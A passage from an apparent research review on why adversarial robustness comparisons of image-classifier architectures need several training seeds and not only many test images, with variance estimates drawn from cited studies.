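*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that, with five training seeds on MNIST, the distance to an adversarial image varied more between images for one seed than between seeds for one image. This is some evidence in favour of comparing architectures on the same images, although the distances came from perturbations that could change any number of pixels.

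### Why many images do not replace several training runs

A paired test can show that two trained networks differ, but not that their architectures caused the difference, because two training runs of the same architecture also produce different networks. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reports that networks with the same architecture and similar accuracy, but different starting weights, had different vulnerable spots. An attack will therefore succeed on some images against one network but not the other, even when both have the same architecture.

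Let s be the standard deviation of the success rate between training runs. If an experimenter trains m networks of one design and attacks a separate sample of n images on each, the standard error of the average success rate is approximately

√[ s²/m + p(1 − p)/(mn) ].

Suppose s is 3 points and p is 30%. Attacking one network on 10,000 images gives a standard error of 3.0 points. Hardly any of that comes from the choice of images, so adding more images cannot bring it below 3. Attacking five networks on 500 images each gives a standard error of 1.6 points with a quarter as many attacks.

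For clean accuracy, s is very small. Jordan's 60,000 fully trained networks had an average accuracy of 94.42% on the CIFAR-10 test set, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Nearly all of this variation was luck with the particular test images. The networks in the top quarter on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, and Jordan estimates that the true standard deviation, over all images of the same kind, is 0.033 points.

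Jordan also trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet and found that the true standard deviation of accuracy between runs rose from 0.034 percentage points on ordinary validation images to 0.257 on sketches of the same objects. Attacked images are also unlike the training data, so robust accuracy could vary more between runs than clean accuracy does. Variance between runs depends on the training recipe too. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, removing data augmentation produced 3.5 times as much variance as removing enough training data to cause the same loss of accuracy.

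Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found much greater variation. They trained ten copies of a four-layer ResNet on MNIST, stopping each at 99.4% accuracy, and ran a verifier on the same 100 images for each network. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. The verifier proved robustness to L-infinity changes of up to 0.007 for an average of 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks. Choosing 100 images at random for each network would by itself produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points. The networks' results on the first 50 images and the other 50 had a correlation of 98.6%, so the differences came from the networks and not from the choice of images.

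Some proofs may have failed on images that are robust, so true robustness may have varied less than this. The result still matters for studies that compare architectures by certificates. Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers that reported improvements in certified robustness. None gave confidence intervals, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points.

Adversarially trained networks have been more consistent under attack. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 using two methods with four seeds each. The standard deviations of robust accuracy against dense and L1 attacks were between 0.3 and 0.8 points. Zhong and colleagues found similar values for few-pixel attacks after few-pixel training. Some studies instead run the attack several times on one network. *RobustBench* (2020) did this with four attack seeds and found very small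 changes in robust accuracy. This is evidence that the attack is stable, but it does not measure variation between training runs.

Most of the family comparisons use networks with standard training, and no study of few-pixel attacks seems to report s, the standard deviation between training runs, for such networks. We can still calculate how small s would have to be for a published gap to count as evidence about architecture. Su and colleagues' 8.8-point gap between VGG16 and AllConv comes from one network of each design. After allowing for the choice of images, it would be significant at the 5% level only if s were below about 2.5 points for both designs. With three training runs per design and many images, the smallest significant gap is about 2.3 times s. That would be 1.1 points if standard networks varied as little as the adversarially trained ResNet-18s, and almost 7 points if s were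 3 points.
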